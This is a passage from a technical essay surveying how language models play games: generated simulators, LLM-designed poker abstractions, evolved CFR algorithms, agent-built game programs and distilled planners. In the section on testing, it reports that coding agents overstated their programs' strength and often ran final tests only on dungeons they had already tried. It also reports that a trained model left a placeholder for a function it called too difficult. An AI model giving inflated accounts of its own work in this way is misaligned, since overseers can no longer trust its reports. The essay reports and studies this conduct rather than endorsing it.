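Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. The count is correct, but Gemini forfeited nearly every game of backgammon, generalized chess and gin rummy, so those three results are weak evidence about planning. After 500 calls to the model, the gin rummy simulator still got only about three quarters of the steps in new games right, mainly because of the game's complicated scoring, and the agent forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against a planner that had the true rules. The clearest evidence that planning helped comes from Connect Four, generalized tic-tac-toe, Quadranto and bargaining, where Gemini seldom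 forfeited and still did much worse than the agent.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, shows how much a model's play can improve just from preventing illegal moves. Such moves had caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a recent chess competition. In the study, Flash wrote code that only blocked illegal moves, and the model still chose its own moves. The code prevented illegal moves in all 145 games tested, and Flash then outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without a search planner.

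In Hand of War, the tenth game, 50 of the agent's 118 losses were forfeits. The agent also lost to an opponent that moved at random, by 119 games to 66, even though its simulator correctly predicted 98% of the steps in new games and its inference function passed 94% of the tests. After closed-deck training, the agent did better, beating Gemini by 95 games to 67. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the model could represent the game more simply because it had no hidden positions to reproduce.

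The backgammon results are also worrying. The simulator predicted 99.93% of steps correctly, but a planner using it lost 185 of 200 games to the same planner using the true rules. This doesn't fit Lehrach and colleagues' statement that neither side clearly won in any of the games without hidden information, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

### Accurate predictions and bad play

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a simulator can pass every test and still make a planner lose. The paper first reproduces the advantage of planning in Connect Four. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a simulator of the game, and MCTS with that simulator beat the same model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1. The model made no illegal moves in those games, so illegal moves don't explain its losses.

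The tests come from random play, but a planner steers towards positions that matter in good play. A simulator can therefore pass every test while missing a rule that decides many well-played games but hardly any random ones.

Such rules are hard to find. When GPT-5.4-mini had the complete rules of several small games, every simulator that passed the tests was correct or very nearly correct in the positions the planner visited. Aguilar Martín confirmed this for all 5,478 reachable positions in tic-tac-toe. Variant rules for Connect Four didn't produce the problem either, because any rule that a planner could exploit also came up often in random games.

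The example that worked is a variant of the generalized chess from the DeepMind study, in which the players try to capture each other's general on a 5×5 board. Normally the game is a draw if both generals survive 100 moves, counting both sides. The variant adds a rule that the player with more pieces then wins. That rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between planners.

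A planner whose simulator lacks the rule assigns no penalty to reaching move 100 a piece behind. Over 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules, it scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the full rules. The difference is 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). The incomplete simulator was right about more than 98% of the positions that came up in its own search, but the few it got wrong decided the games.

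For that comparison, Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete simulator by hand to isolate the effect of the one rule. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 simulators from a rulebook that left the rule out. Nine of them passed tests based on 40 random games, and the planner did 15.4 points worse with those nine. No simulator passed in the ten cases where the rule had decided at least one of the test games.

The expected harm follows a simple formula:

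expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

The play cost is how much worse the planner does without the rule, r is the probability that a random game reveals the rule, and N is the number of test games. If r is 2.5%, 40 games miss the rule 36% of the time. Five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss it 88% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 120 games.

The experiment depends on a rulebook that omits a rule. When the rulebook included that rule, all 20 generated simulators passed and the planner played almost as well as with the true rules. For a board game with complete written rules, the remaining danger is that the model mistranslates a rule that random play rarely tests. The danger is greater where no complete rulebook exists, as in most negotiations.

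### Finding the error and repairing it

Adding test games from competent play makes a missing rule more likely to cause a failed test, but it did not lead the models to add the rule. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini 54 real examples in which the rule had decided the game, and neither model inferred the rule. Adding artificial examples, from positions that can't arise in play, made the results worse, and GPT-5.4's simulator then got fewer than 1% of the steps right.

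Part of the failure at first seemed to be the experiment's fault, because the error messages had been cut off before the correct values. With full error messages, all 12 new attempts still left the rule out. In nine of them, the model fixed everything else and stalled at about 99.9% accuracy. Small trials with two other model families had similar results. In one, Claude Sonnet examined the mismatched results but followed the rulebook over the recorded games, concluding that calling the game a draw "already matched the specification".

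Inference functions can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín showed this with an artificial game called Beacon, in which each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. Each player takes eight turns and must make a safe move every time. Which moves are safe depends on the player's own type, and any other move loses at once. The survivors then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the earlier moves. Good players always reach the final guess, but random players do so only once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that reverses the opponent's type in the final round only. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it lost all 1,200 of its matches. With a correct function, every match was a draw.

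Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the error. That planner must use a trusted version of the game, because a planner with the faulty code might avoid the positions where the code is wrong. A systematic search through Beacon's positions, deepest first, also found the error after 17 positions, but in most games the number of positions grows too fast for such a search.

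More generally, if an inference function is finished before the test games are drawn and then passes all N of them, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of such games contain a position where it is wrong. For 2,000 games, that is 0.15%. The bound applies only to the kind of game tested. If each test game is equally likely to be played randomly or competently, the bound for competent games is 6/N, or 0.3%.

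These remedies all require something reliable to compare the code with. A team that already has a correct simulator doesn't need a generated one. A team that can only play the real game can record strong players' games and use them as tests. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a check closer to what a planner needs. It compares the generated program with real Atari games after several simulated moves, when small errors have had time to add up.

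### Writing out the whole game tree

Researchers have mostly used code world models with search planners, which offer no guarantee in games with hidden information. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) instead uses a language model to translate written rules into a complete game tree for Gambit, a program that computes Nash equilibria.

Hidden information is the difficult part. When asked to write the whole game tree at once, the models tended to give players knowledge they shouldn't have, so the team split the task in two. The model first works out which positions a player can't tell apart and writes only the code that groups them into information sets. It then writes the full tree using that code as a guide, with up to three attempts to fix any reported errors.

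The team tested this on 18 small games, 11 with hidden information, and made five attempts at each. Without the first step, GPT-4o produced a correct tree for only two of the games with hidden information. With it, GPT-4o got all 18 games right at least once, and 11 of the 18 right on every attempt. It translated the largest game, Kuhn poker, which has 25 decision nodes, correctly in two of five attempts. On a separate set of 112 descriptions, nearly all for games with two players and two actions each, every translation was correct by the second attempt.

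Deng and colleagues checked the trees by hand, which is impractical for larger games. Error messages catch only code that fails to run, so they miss errors such as a misplaced information set. A tree also lists every position separately, which limits the size of the game it can describe. A program states each rule once, so a short program can describe a game whose tree would be far too large to write out.

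In principle, a solver could use a code world model just as a planner does. Aguilar Martín ran CFR+ on hand-written versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker that used the same kind of interface as the generated simulators. In Leduc, exploitability fell to 0.042 chips per game after 1,000 iterations. The observation function reported only the current betting round, so positions with different earlier bets looked identical. CFR has no guarantee when players forget what they once knew, so the solver had to use the full public history. A generated simulator with the same kind of observation function would work in a planner, but a solver using it would lose the guarantee without any visible error. Lehrach and colleagues didn't try CFR on their generated code.

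### How much depends on the model

Writing a correct simulator seems to need a capable model. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to write one in a single attempt without repairs. They first trained it to imitate correct simulators, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing tests. The training used 23 games, and the table shows the results on seven others.

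| Share of tests passed | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compiles and has the required functions | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Random games run without errors | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Follows the rules of the game | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Infers hidden histories correctly | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| **Overall score** | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

The overall score makes the trained model look better than it is, because most of the points are for code that runs, whether or not it describes the right game. In some programs, the model wrote a placeholder for the inference function and added a comment that the function was too difficult. Another language model wrote the test scenarios for the rules, and they may contain errors. Serapio and colleagues did not test any of the simulators with a planner, but a program that follows so few of the rules would be of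 little use to one.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-game comparison with a current model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the best models. The closest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract single-player games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

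*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a simulator of each game, checks it against everything observed so far, simplifies it and plans with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...* (Rodionov, 2026) then compared four versions of a simpler agent to find out which parts of the design mattered. All four could run code, but one had to keep only written notes on how the game worked, while the other three also had to maintain a simulator. The table gives their average scores, where higher is better. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much the model reasons.

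| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Simulator | Simulator, simplified regularly | Simulator, simplified and tested against past play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator without testing it lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with tests scored highest in every setting, though it used far more computation and led by only about two points in the last row. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Changing the model or its reasoning effort often mattered more than changing the design.

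With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, the notes-only version completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with the tested simulator still scored higher, and it also completed every level at a lower effort setting. The public games are the easier part of the benchmark. They also came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have seen them in training, although the agent wasn't told which benchmark it was playing.

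These results also affect how to interpret Aguilar Martín's failed repairs. ARC-AGI-3 has no rulebook, so an agent that completes a level has normally inferred at least some of the rules from observation. However, those rules come up constantly and the agent can run its own experiments, while the missing chess rule rarely applied and contradicted the written rules. Only a new experiment would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or a later model would notice such a rule.

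The ARC-AGI-3 games have no opponent, so a player who misunderstands a rule loses some actions and can try again. An opponent who notices the same misunderstanding can exploit it in every game. The notes-only agent's success therefore shows that a strong model can explore and plan without maintaining a simulator, but not that it could do so against a strong opponent.

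## The case for a language model that designs parts of the solver

A code world model gives a planner the rules of a game, but human experts still have to write the planner or solver. A language model can do some of that work too. It can group situations that a solver should treat as the same, rewrite the solver's algorithm, or write a complete program that plays the game. The model does this before play begins, so a match needs no calls to it, and researchers can measure the result's quality before anyone relies on it.

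### Choosing which hands to treat alike

Developers of poker solvers usually sort hands into buckets by a number such as the chance of winning, and someone has to write a program to calculate that number for each new game. In their Abstraction Agent, Li and Huang replaced this program with a language model's judgement.

The model first reads the rules and proposes three to eight features of a hand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For each feature, it also describes a typical hand at 0, 0.5 and 1. One feature it proposed for hold'em was the potential to improve. A hand scores 0 if it has no chance of completing a straight or flush, 0.5 if it has a slim chance, and 1 if many cards would complete either. The model then scores every hand on every feature, 20 to 30 hands at a time. The descriptions keep the scores comparable from one batch to the next.

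The last two phases don't need a language model. A program drops any feature whose scores barely vary. If the correlation between two features is stronger than 0.9, it keeps only the one that varies more. K-means clustering then sorts the hands into the chosen number of buckets. The whole process takes about a dozen calls to the model and rarely more than 15 minutes.

Li and Huang tested the agent with GPT-5.5 on two hold'em positions that the developers of Libratus had published, each with one shared card still to come. The baseline grouped hands by expected hand strength, a hand's average chance of winning against a random opposing hand. The researchers solved the game with each set of buckets, then calculated the solution's exact exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent who can tell all the hands apart would win against it. The table gives exploitability as a percentage of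 the pot, averaged over ten runs of the agent.

| Buckets | Position 1, agent | Position 1, baseline | Position 2, agent | Position 2, baseline | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.37 | 3.35 | 13.59 | 10.88 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 4.83 | 5.92 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 2.56 | 0.38 |

With 20 buckets the agent did worse than the baseline, but with 100 it cut exploitability by 62%. Hand strength is a single number, so once the buckets separate strong, medium and weak hands, adding more buckets helps less. The agent's features can also distinguish a fairly good hand that the last card could ruin from a poor hand that the last card could greatly improve, even if both win equally often.

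Weaker models did not match this result. With 100 buckets, Llama 3.3 70B had ratios of 1.07 and 1.36 in the two positions, and Qwen 2.5 32B had 1.96 and 3.70. A standard method that exactly calculates each hand's average strength, and how much that strength depends on the last card, beat GPT-5.5. With 50 buckets, its exploitability was 0.53% and 2.54% of the pot, about half the agent's figure or less. It is therefore better to use existing calculators in a game as well studied as poker, and the agent is meant for games that don't have them.

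GPT-5.5 has probably read a great deal about poker, so it may have remembered these features instead of working them out. To test this, Li and Huang invented a game called ROVER Trials. Each player secretly receives a vehicle with a power and a grip from 0 to 4 and a speciality in one of five terrains. The players bet, a randomly chosen terrain is revealed, they bet again, and the vehicle that travels farther wins the pot:

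distance = power + grip (on the three rough terrains) + 10 (on the vehicle's own terrain)

The simple baseline groups vehicles by expected distance, which is power + 0.6 × grip + 2. The speciality bonus adds 2 to every vehicle's average, so this baseline ignores speciality. If a rock specialist and an ice specialist have the same power and grip, it treats them as equals, although one of them will win by 10 whenever the terrain is rock or ice.

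GPT-5.5 beat this baseline by 8% with five buckets and by 34% with 30. That isn't a demanding test, since the baseline ignores such an important part of the game, and Llama 3.3 also beat the baseline with ten or more buckets. When GPT-5.5 was compared with a better baseline, which also uses how much the distance varies between terrains, the difference was within the margin of error. The model can't have memorised a strategy for ROVER Trials, so it must have worked out useful features from the rules. But the game is closely related to poker, with antes, raises and folds.

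Li and Huang also ran the agent on mahjong and on Omaha, a poker game with four private cards. The resulting groups looked sensible, but Li and Huang didn't measure exploitability. There is also no open-source CFR solver for mahjong that could use the groups.

### Evolving the algorithm

Since 2007, researchers have made CFR much faster by changing how it weighs old regrets against new ones and how it averages its strategies. They found these changes by intuition and trial and error. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such changes with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by mutation and selection.

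AlphaEvolve started from CFR+ and could rewrite the three functions that add new regrets to the running totals, turn the totals into a strategy, and average the strategies. At each step, it picked a program from its collection, favouring the better ones, and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to change the code to reduce exploitability. It then ran the new program for 1,000 iterations on four small games, calculated the exploitability exactly, and added the program to the collection if it worked. The games were Leduc poker, three-player Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice with five-sided dice, and four-card Goofspiel, a bidding game.

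The best program, VAD-CFR, was complicated, so the team removed its parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested the remaining program each time on 14 games that the search had not used. Three parts were essential.

The most important change was to leave the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy, because early strategies are erratic. Without this change, exploitability in a typical test game was about 100 times as high. However, 500 is half the length of the runs AlphaEvolve used to score programs, so the best number may differ for longer runs.

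The program also forgets negative regrets quickly. On iteration t, it multiplies each running total by

tᵏ / (tᵏ + 1)

before adding the new regret, with k = 1.5 for positive totals and k = −0.1 for negative ones. On iteration 100, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value and a negative one only 39%. After five such iterations, less than 1% of the negative total is left. In the original CFR, an action that did badly early on has to work off its whole negative total before the strategy uses it again. CFR+ goes further than VAD-CFR in this respect and resets negative totals to zero immediately.

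The third change is a prediction that the next regrets will resemble the latest ones. In the simplified version that the team derived from VAD-CFR, the probability of action a is proportional to

max( 0, d · R(a) + r(a) / (1 + t/100) )^1.5

where R(a) is the running total, d is the discount just described and r(a) is the latest regret. The prediction counts the latest regret a second time, at half weight on iteration 100 and less after that. The exponent of 1.5 favours the leading actions. If the terms in brackets for two actions are 4 and 1, ordinary regret matching gives probabilities of 80% and 20%, while this formula gives 89% and 11%.

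VAD-CFR had lower exploitability than seven existing versions of CFR on 15 of the 18 games. At most four of those wins were on games used in the search, so it won on at least 11 of the 14 others. A simplified version, WOP-CFR, keeps only the three essential changes. Its exploitability was about six times as high as VAD-CFR's on a typical game from the search but about a quarter lower on a typical test game, so much of VAD-CFR's complexity had been fitted to the four games used in the search.

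AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of PSRO, the algorithm Gemp and colleagues used to find new instructions for negotiators. In each round, PSRO adds a best response to a mixture of the strategies already on its list, and AlphaEvolve rewrote the function that chooses the mixture. Its version, SHOR-PSRO, blended a predictive form of regret matching with a preference for the best single strategy, and changed the blend over time. Removing either the blending or the change over time slightly improved results on the test games. The team's simplified version, PM-PSRO, subtracts the average payoff of all the strategies on the list from each strategy's payoff, then runs regret matching on the differences. Both versions outperformed the existing methods on 12 of the 18 games.

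These algorithms improve on ones that specialists have worked on for years, but the results have important limitations. Li and colleagues report a single run of AlphaEvolve. Several test games were larger versions of those used in the search, and people had to decide which parts of the programs to keep. There is no proof that the new algorithms converge to an equilibrium, whereas the original CFR has one for two-player zero-sum games. The search also depends on calculating exploitability exactly, which limited the team to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets, compared with 57 million in the abstract poker game that Zinkevich and colleagues solved in 2007.

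A language model can also write the strategies themselves. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of PSRO but has Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as a Python program. The model reads the code of the strategies in the current mixture, or a summary of it, and writes a program to beat them. In one version, the model revises any program that loses, and in another, AlphaEvolve searches for a better one.

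The team tested the resulting mixtures in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs that people had written for competitions. Equilibrium play would only break even on average. The table shows the average score per match and the loss to the most successful opponent.

| Agent | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's programs, revised if they lose | 159.8 | 37.7 |
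| Gemini's programs, improved by AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B predicting each move directly | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Contextual regret minimization | 164.8 | 16.3 |

The written programs did far better than the neural networks, and people can read them to see how they play. However, contextual regret minimization, an older method that uses no language model, had a higher average and a smaller worst loss than either version. Improving the programs with AlphaEvolve made them harder to beat but less profitable, because it optimised them against the strongest strategies found so far rather than against weak players.

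### Writing the whole player

For *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (2025), Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to write complete poker bots. Each model had five rounds to improve its bot, and the bots then played six-player no-limit hold'em against each other. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots came first. Bots from the better models tended to play a balanced or aggressive style, while those from weaker models played more defensively. Without a match against a solver or a strong human, the ranking doesn't show how good the winner was, because a bot can win such a tournament by taking chips from bad players.

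Chess has a common scale of strength, so the results are easier to interpret. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex wrote 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, without being given chess knowledge or design advice. The best engines reached an Elo rating of about 1900 to 2100, roughly the level of a strong club player. A typical engine in a mainstream language took a few prompts and $2 to $30 of computing. Chess programming is well documented and the best human-made engines are far stronger, so the agents produced cheap, competent versions of a known design. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and earlier models, which are now out of date.

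Newer models have done much better at harder games. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, a basic interface to it and an empty file. Each agent had one session to write a program that plays the game without calling a language model. The agents had no human help and no stated time limit. The games were the strategy game StarCraft II, an open-source version of Civilization, and an unpublished dungeon game written by one of the team. The table shows the share of new test games that the finished programs won, averaged over several sessions.

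| Game and opponent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished dungeon game | 39% | 85% | 98% |
| StarCraft II, "Elite" built-in AI | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest cheating built-in AI | not reported | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one built-in opponent | not reported | 5% | 100% |

The dungeon game is the best evidence that an agent can build a specialist for a game it has never seen. Each session took GPT-6 Astra about an hour or less and cost $14.85 on average. Most of the skill came from experimenting with the game. When agents had to write the program in one attempt without playing, even the best model averaged no more than 27%. A general agent therefore doesn't need expert knowledge of a game if it can play it many times while it works. Self-play has a similar requirement, but programs like Ataraxos play millions of games, far more than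 the agents needed.

The opponents in StarCraft and Civilization were fixed programs, which don't look for weaknesses. Specialist programs had beaten StarCraft II's cheating AIs by 2018, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019. The agents' programs also tended to be tailored to the opponents they had practised against. The programs GPT-6 Astra built to play against the Elite AI won at most one game in six against the strongest cheating AI. Its Civilization programs won every game in the setting they were built for, but only 74% of the decided games in seven other settings. They did worst when there was a second opponent.

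*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes a program, built by agents, that is better than every published rival at Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. With a limit of ten minutes per level, it solved 10 more levels than the previous best program on one standard collection of 3,272 levels, and 18 more on the other, which has 10,043. It also solved 24 levels that no program had solved before.

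The project took 14 days, about 430 subagents, 15,000 processor-hours and around $3,500 worth of model use. Healey wrote none of the code but steered the work throughout, limited each experiment to one hypothesis, and barred the agents from reading rival programs' code. He also gave them a verifier they could not edit, which replayed every solution move by move. Sokoban has no opponent, so a solution that passes this check is correct. No such check exists for a poker strategy, because a strategy that has won every match may still lose to the next opponent.

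### Testing the program against an opponent who adapts

Agents that build their own specialist programs also have to judge when those programs are good enough, and so far they have tended to overrate them. In the chess study, the agents typically overestimated their engines' strength by 200 to 1,100 Elo points. A player rated 200 Elo points below an opponent scores only about a quarter of the available game points. The agents had played too few test games, with too little thinking time per move. A few of the engines also called an existing chess library instead of working out the moves themselves.

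Huang and Xiao found that agents measured their programs fairly accurately during development but usually exaggerated in their final claims. In 65 of 91 sessions on the dungeon game, the final test used only dungeons the agent had already tried. In Civilization, one GPT-5.6 Sol session ran for about 190 hours and 50,000 tool calls before the researchers stopped it, and its program won none of its 16 test games. Two other sessions in the same setting produced programs that won 12 and 16.

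Better tests can improve the program. Huang and Xiao paused sessions partway through and continued each one twice, once with the same test dungeons and once with new ones. With Claude Fable 5, new dungeons led to a better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). The new dungeons had no clear effect for Claude Opus 5, whose programs mostly scored near the maximum already, or for Claude Sonnet 5, which in several sessions never ran the tests.

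Testing on new dungeons is enough for a game against the environment, but a program that faces an intelligent opponent also needs to be tested against one trying to beat it. An agent could calculate exploitability exactly in a small version of the game, as AlphaEvolve did. For the full game, it could train a second program only to defeat the first, which is how Meta's researchers found that DORA was still far from equilibrium in two-player Diplomacy. This takes more computing, but probably not too much, since training Ataraxos from scratch cost only a few thousand dollars, about as much as the agents' work on Sokoban. Agents can already write the training code for at least a simple game. Huang and Xiao cite a 2026 study by Joshua Sherwood, Ben Aybar and Benjamin Kaplan in which coding agents built a self-play system for Connect Four, modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, that performed about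 as well as an external solver. Connect Four has no hidden information, so the agents didn't have to deal with bluffing or mixed strategies.

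## The case for training the language model to plan by itself

Most of the systems described so far need a solver, a search planner or a purpose-built program while they play. Another view is that this need is temporary, because a language model can be trained to play alone. It can learn by imitating a solver's good moves or from wins and losses in a game. Training a model to directly produce what a slower search or solver would have output is called distillation.

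DeepMind's AlphaZero shows why training a language model to plan by itself might work. It learned chess and Go by expert iteration, which alternates two steps. First, a search planner guided by a neural network finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to predict those moves, which gives it some of the planner's skill and improves the next round of searches. AlphaZero still searches when it plays, because the search finds things the network misses. A language model might not need a separate planner, since it can write out its own calculations before it answers.

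A language model that has learned only the solver's answers will do well in positions similar to those it trained on, while one that has learned to search can also correct its first answer when that turns out to be wrong.

### Search outside and inside the model

The clearest early comparison is *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), in which a Google DeepMind team trained a model called MAV on chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini models, but it was trained only on game data, so it can't hold a conversation.

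The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions, and the engine Stockfish had analysed each for at least a second. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted an advantage of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

MAV learned to read a position, list the legal moves with their chances of winning, and name the best one. Being a pawn ahead, for example, gives a 59% chance of winning. MAV also learned to write out the board after a move, so it can follow a game without a program that knows the rules.

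MAV reaches an estimated Elo rating of 2923, grandmaster level, by playing the move it rates highest. This is already distillation, because a single output from the model replaces the engine's search.

In external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and calls MAV once for each new position. MAV writes the new board, lists the legal moves and estimates their values. The program picks the next move to explore by the score

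Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

As in the UCT formula, Q is the average result, N counts visits, and c sets the weight of exploration. The new term, P, is a probability based on MAV's initial ratings of the moves. The five moves that MAV rates highest share 95% of the probability, and the other 5% is spread evenly over all legal moves. With c = 1 and 100 visits to a position, an untried move with P = 0.6 gets a bonus of 6, while one with P = 0.02 gets 0.2. The search therefore spends little time on moves that MAV initially rates poorly.

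| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not reported |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

With 2,000 simulations, the search adds 286 points, enough to score about 84% against MAV alone. Beyond the first 100 simulations, each doubling adds about 50 points on average. The absolute ratings are less reliable than the gains because they are based on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and Stockfish had two seconds per move while the largest search took 12 minutes. Search also helped in the other games, and in Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points and 1,000 added 401.

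In internal search, MAV searches without calling an outside program. To train it, the team built small search trees from Stockfish's evaluations, wrote each one out as text, and fine-tuned MAV to produce such text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each step and how many steps to look ahead. MAV lists its most promising moves, writes the board after each one, evaluates the opponent's replies, and carries the results back to the starting position.

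Suppose MAV first estimates a 62% chance of winning with move A and 58% with move B. After it writes out the opponent's replies, its estimates drop to 35% for A and 55% for B, assuming the best reply to each, so it plays B. In one real position, MAV's first choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move, a capture, after exploring its top three moves one step further.

Playing strength rose with the length of the written search, though Schultz and colleagues show this only in a graph, without exact figures. The searches were small, and the largest tested considered four moves at each of two steps, so it covered at most 21 positions (1 + 4 + 16). MAV produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

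MAV generalizes beyond the positions it was trained on. Only about 10% of the chess positions in its evaluation games were in its training data, and almost none of those between moves 20 and 50 were. On randomly generated boards that could never arise in normal play, it chose a legal move 99.6% of the time. Internal search goes further by performing a calculation for the position on the board.

None of these results extended beyond the games MAV had trained on. Stockfish supplied the values for both the single positions and the search trees, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable engine and a lot of game data. MAV also remained weaker than Stockfish, which was rated 3474 at its highest setting, 265 points above MAV's best result with external search.

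The written search would need a different design for poker. It gives each position one value and picks one best move. That is right for chess, but a poker player who had learned it perfectly would still be predictable.

### Putting a mixed strategy into words

Training material for poker would have to convey probabilities, and human writing about the game is a poor source of them. Wang and colleagues, whose rules for explaining a commercial solver's strategy were described earlier, first tried fine-tuning a Qwen model on posts from a poker forum. The model picked up vocabulary and rules of thumb but didn't reliably learn how to divide a player's possible hands between actions. Forum posts tend to discuss single memorable hands, and people usually recommend one action instead of a mixture.

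The team therefore based its decision tree on more than 250 million solver decisions. The tree's input includes the shared cards, the betting so far, and solver-based estimates such as a hand's expected winnings. At each branching point, a small formula uses at most five of these quantities to divide the probability among the branches. Each end point corresponds to a single action. If 60% of the probability reaches "call" end points and 40% reaches "raise" end points, the strategy is to call 60% of the time and raise 40%.

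A path through the tree doesn't explain much by itself, so a program looks for a contrasting hand, one that a player could hold in the same situation but that the solver plays differently. The program finds where the two hands' paths through the tree split and describes the difference in words.

In one example, the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and a player holding a ten and a nine faces a raise. Only a seven would complete a straight. Without help, language models mostly folded. The solver never folds this hand and mixes calls with raises. The contrasting hand, a jack and a four, also needs a seven, but the solver folds it. Under the rule, the ten and nine have a stronger draw and a higher expected value. Given this rule, GPT-5.5 moved towards the solver's mixture of calls and raises.

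The team measured the distance between the model's strategy and the solver's as the average absolute difference between the probabilities they gave each action. If the solver calls 60% of the time and raises 40%, and the model folds 30%, calls 50% and raises 20%, the distance is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2. The table shows average distances over eight language model configurations, for hold'em and for a small version of Liar's Dice, in which players bid on hidden dice.

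| What the model receives | Hold'em | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|
| The situation and its own hand or dice | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| The same, plus numerical summaries | 0.256 | 0.171 |
| The same, plus the path through the tree | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| The same, plus a rule with a contrasting case | 0.100 | 0.105 |

In hold'em, the raw numbers made the models' answers worse and the comparison with another hand improved them most, so how a solver's output is put into words matters a good deal. The rules also help with more than picking the most common action. When the models already had that action right, the contrasting hand still brought their probabilities closer to the solver's than the path alone did.

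The tree itself summarizes the solver's strategy well. In two complete endgames on the last betting round, a perfect opponent could gain only about 0.35% of the pot against a tree limited to five quantities per branching point.

Wang and colleagues only put these rules in the language models' prompts. They did not train the models on the rules or have them play full hands. The study therefore offers promising training material, but no evidence yet that a model could learn the strategy and then play without the solver. ToolPoker's no-tool control is a reason for caution, since it learned to sound like a solver but still lost.

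### Learning an equilibrium policy for Diplomacy

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to play Diplomacy without messages. The model does not run a solver during play. It was trained towards the kind of policy that piKL, Cicero's planning algorithm, produces, in which the probability of a set of orders depends on its expected value and on how likely a human-like player would be to choose it.

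A player has too many possible combinations of orders to list, so DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time. Its prompt describes the board in words and lists the orders already chosen this turn and the candidate orders for the next unit.

Choosing one unit at a time could easily spoil the coordination between units. To prevent this, the training target for the first unit takes into account everything the other units might do afterwards. Suppose a player has two armies, and piKL gives these weights to the four combinations:

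| | Second army supports | Second army holds |
|---|---|---|
| **First army attacks** | 6 | 1 |
| **First army holds** | 1 | 2 |

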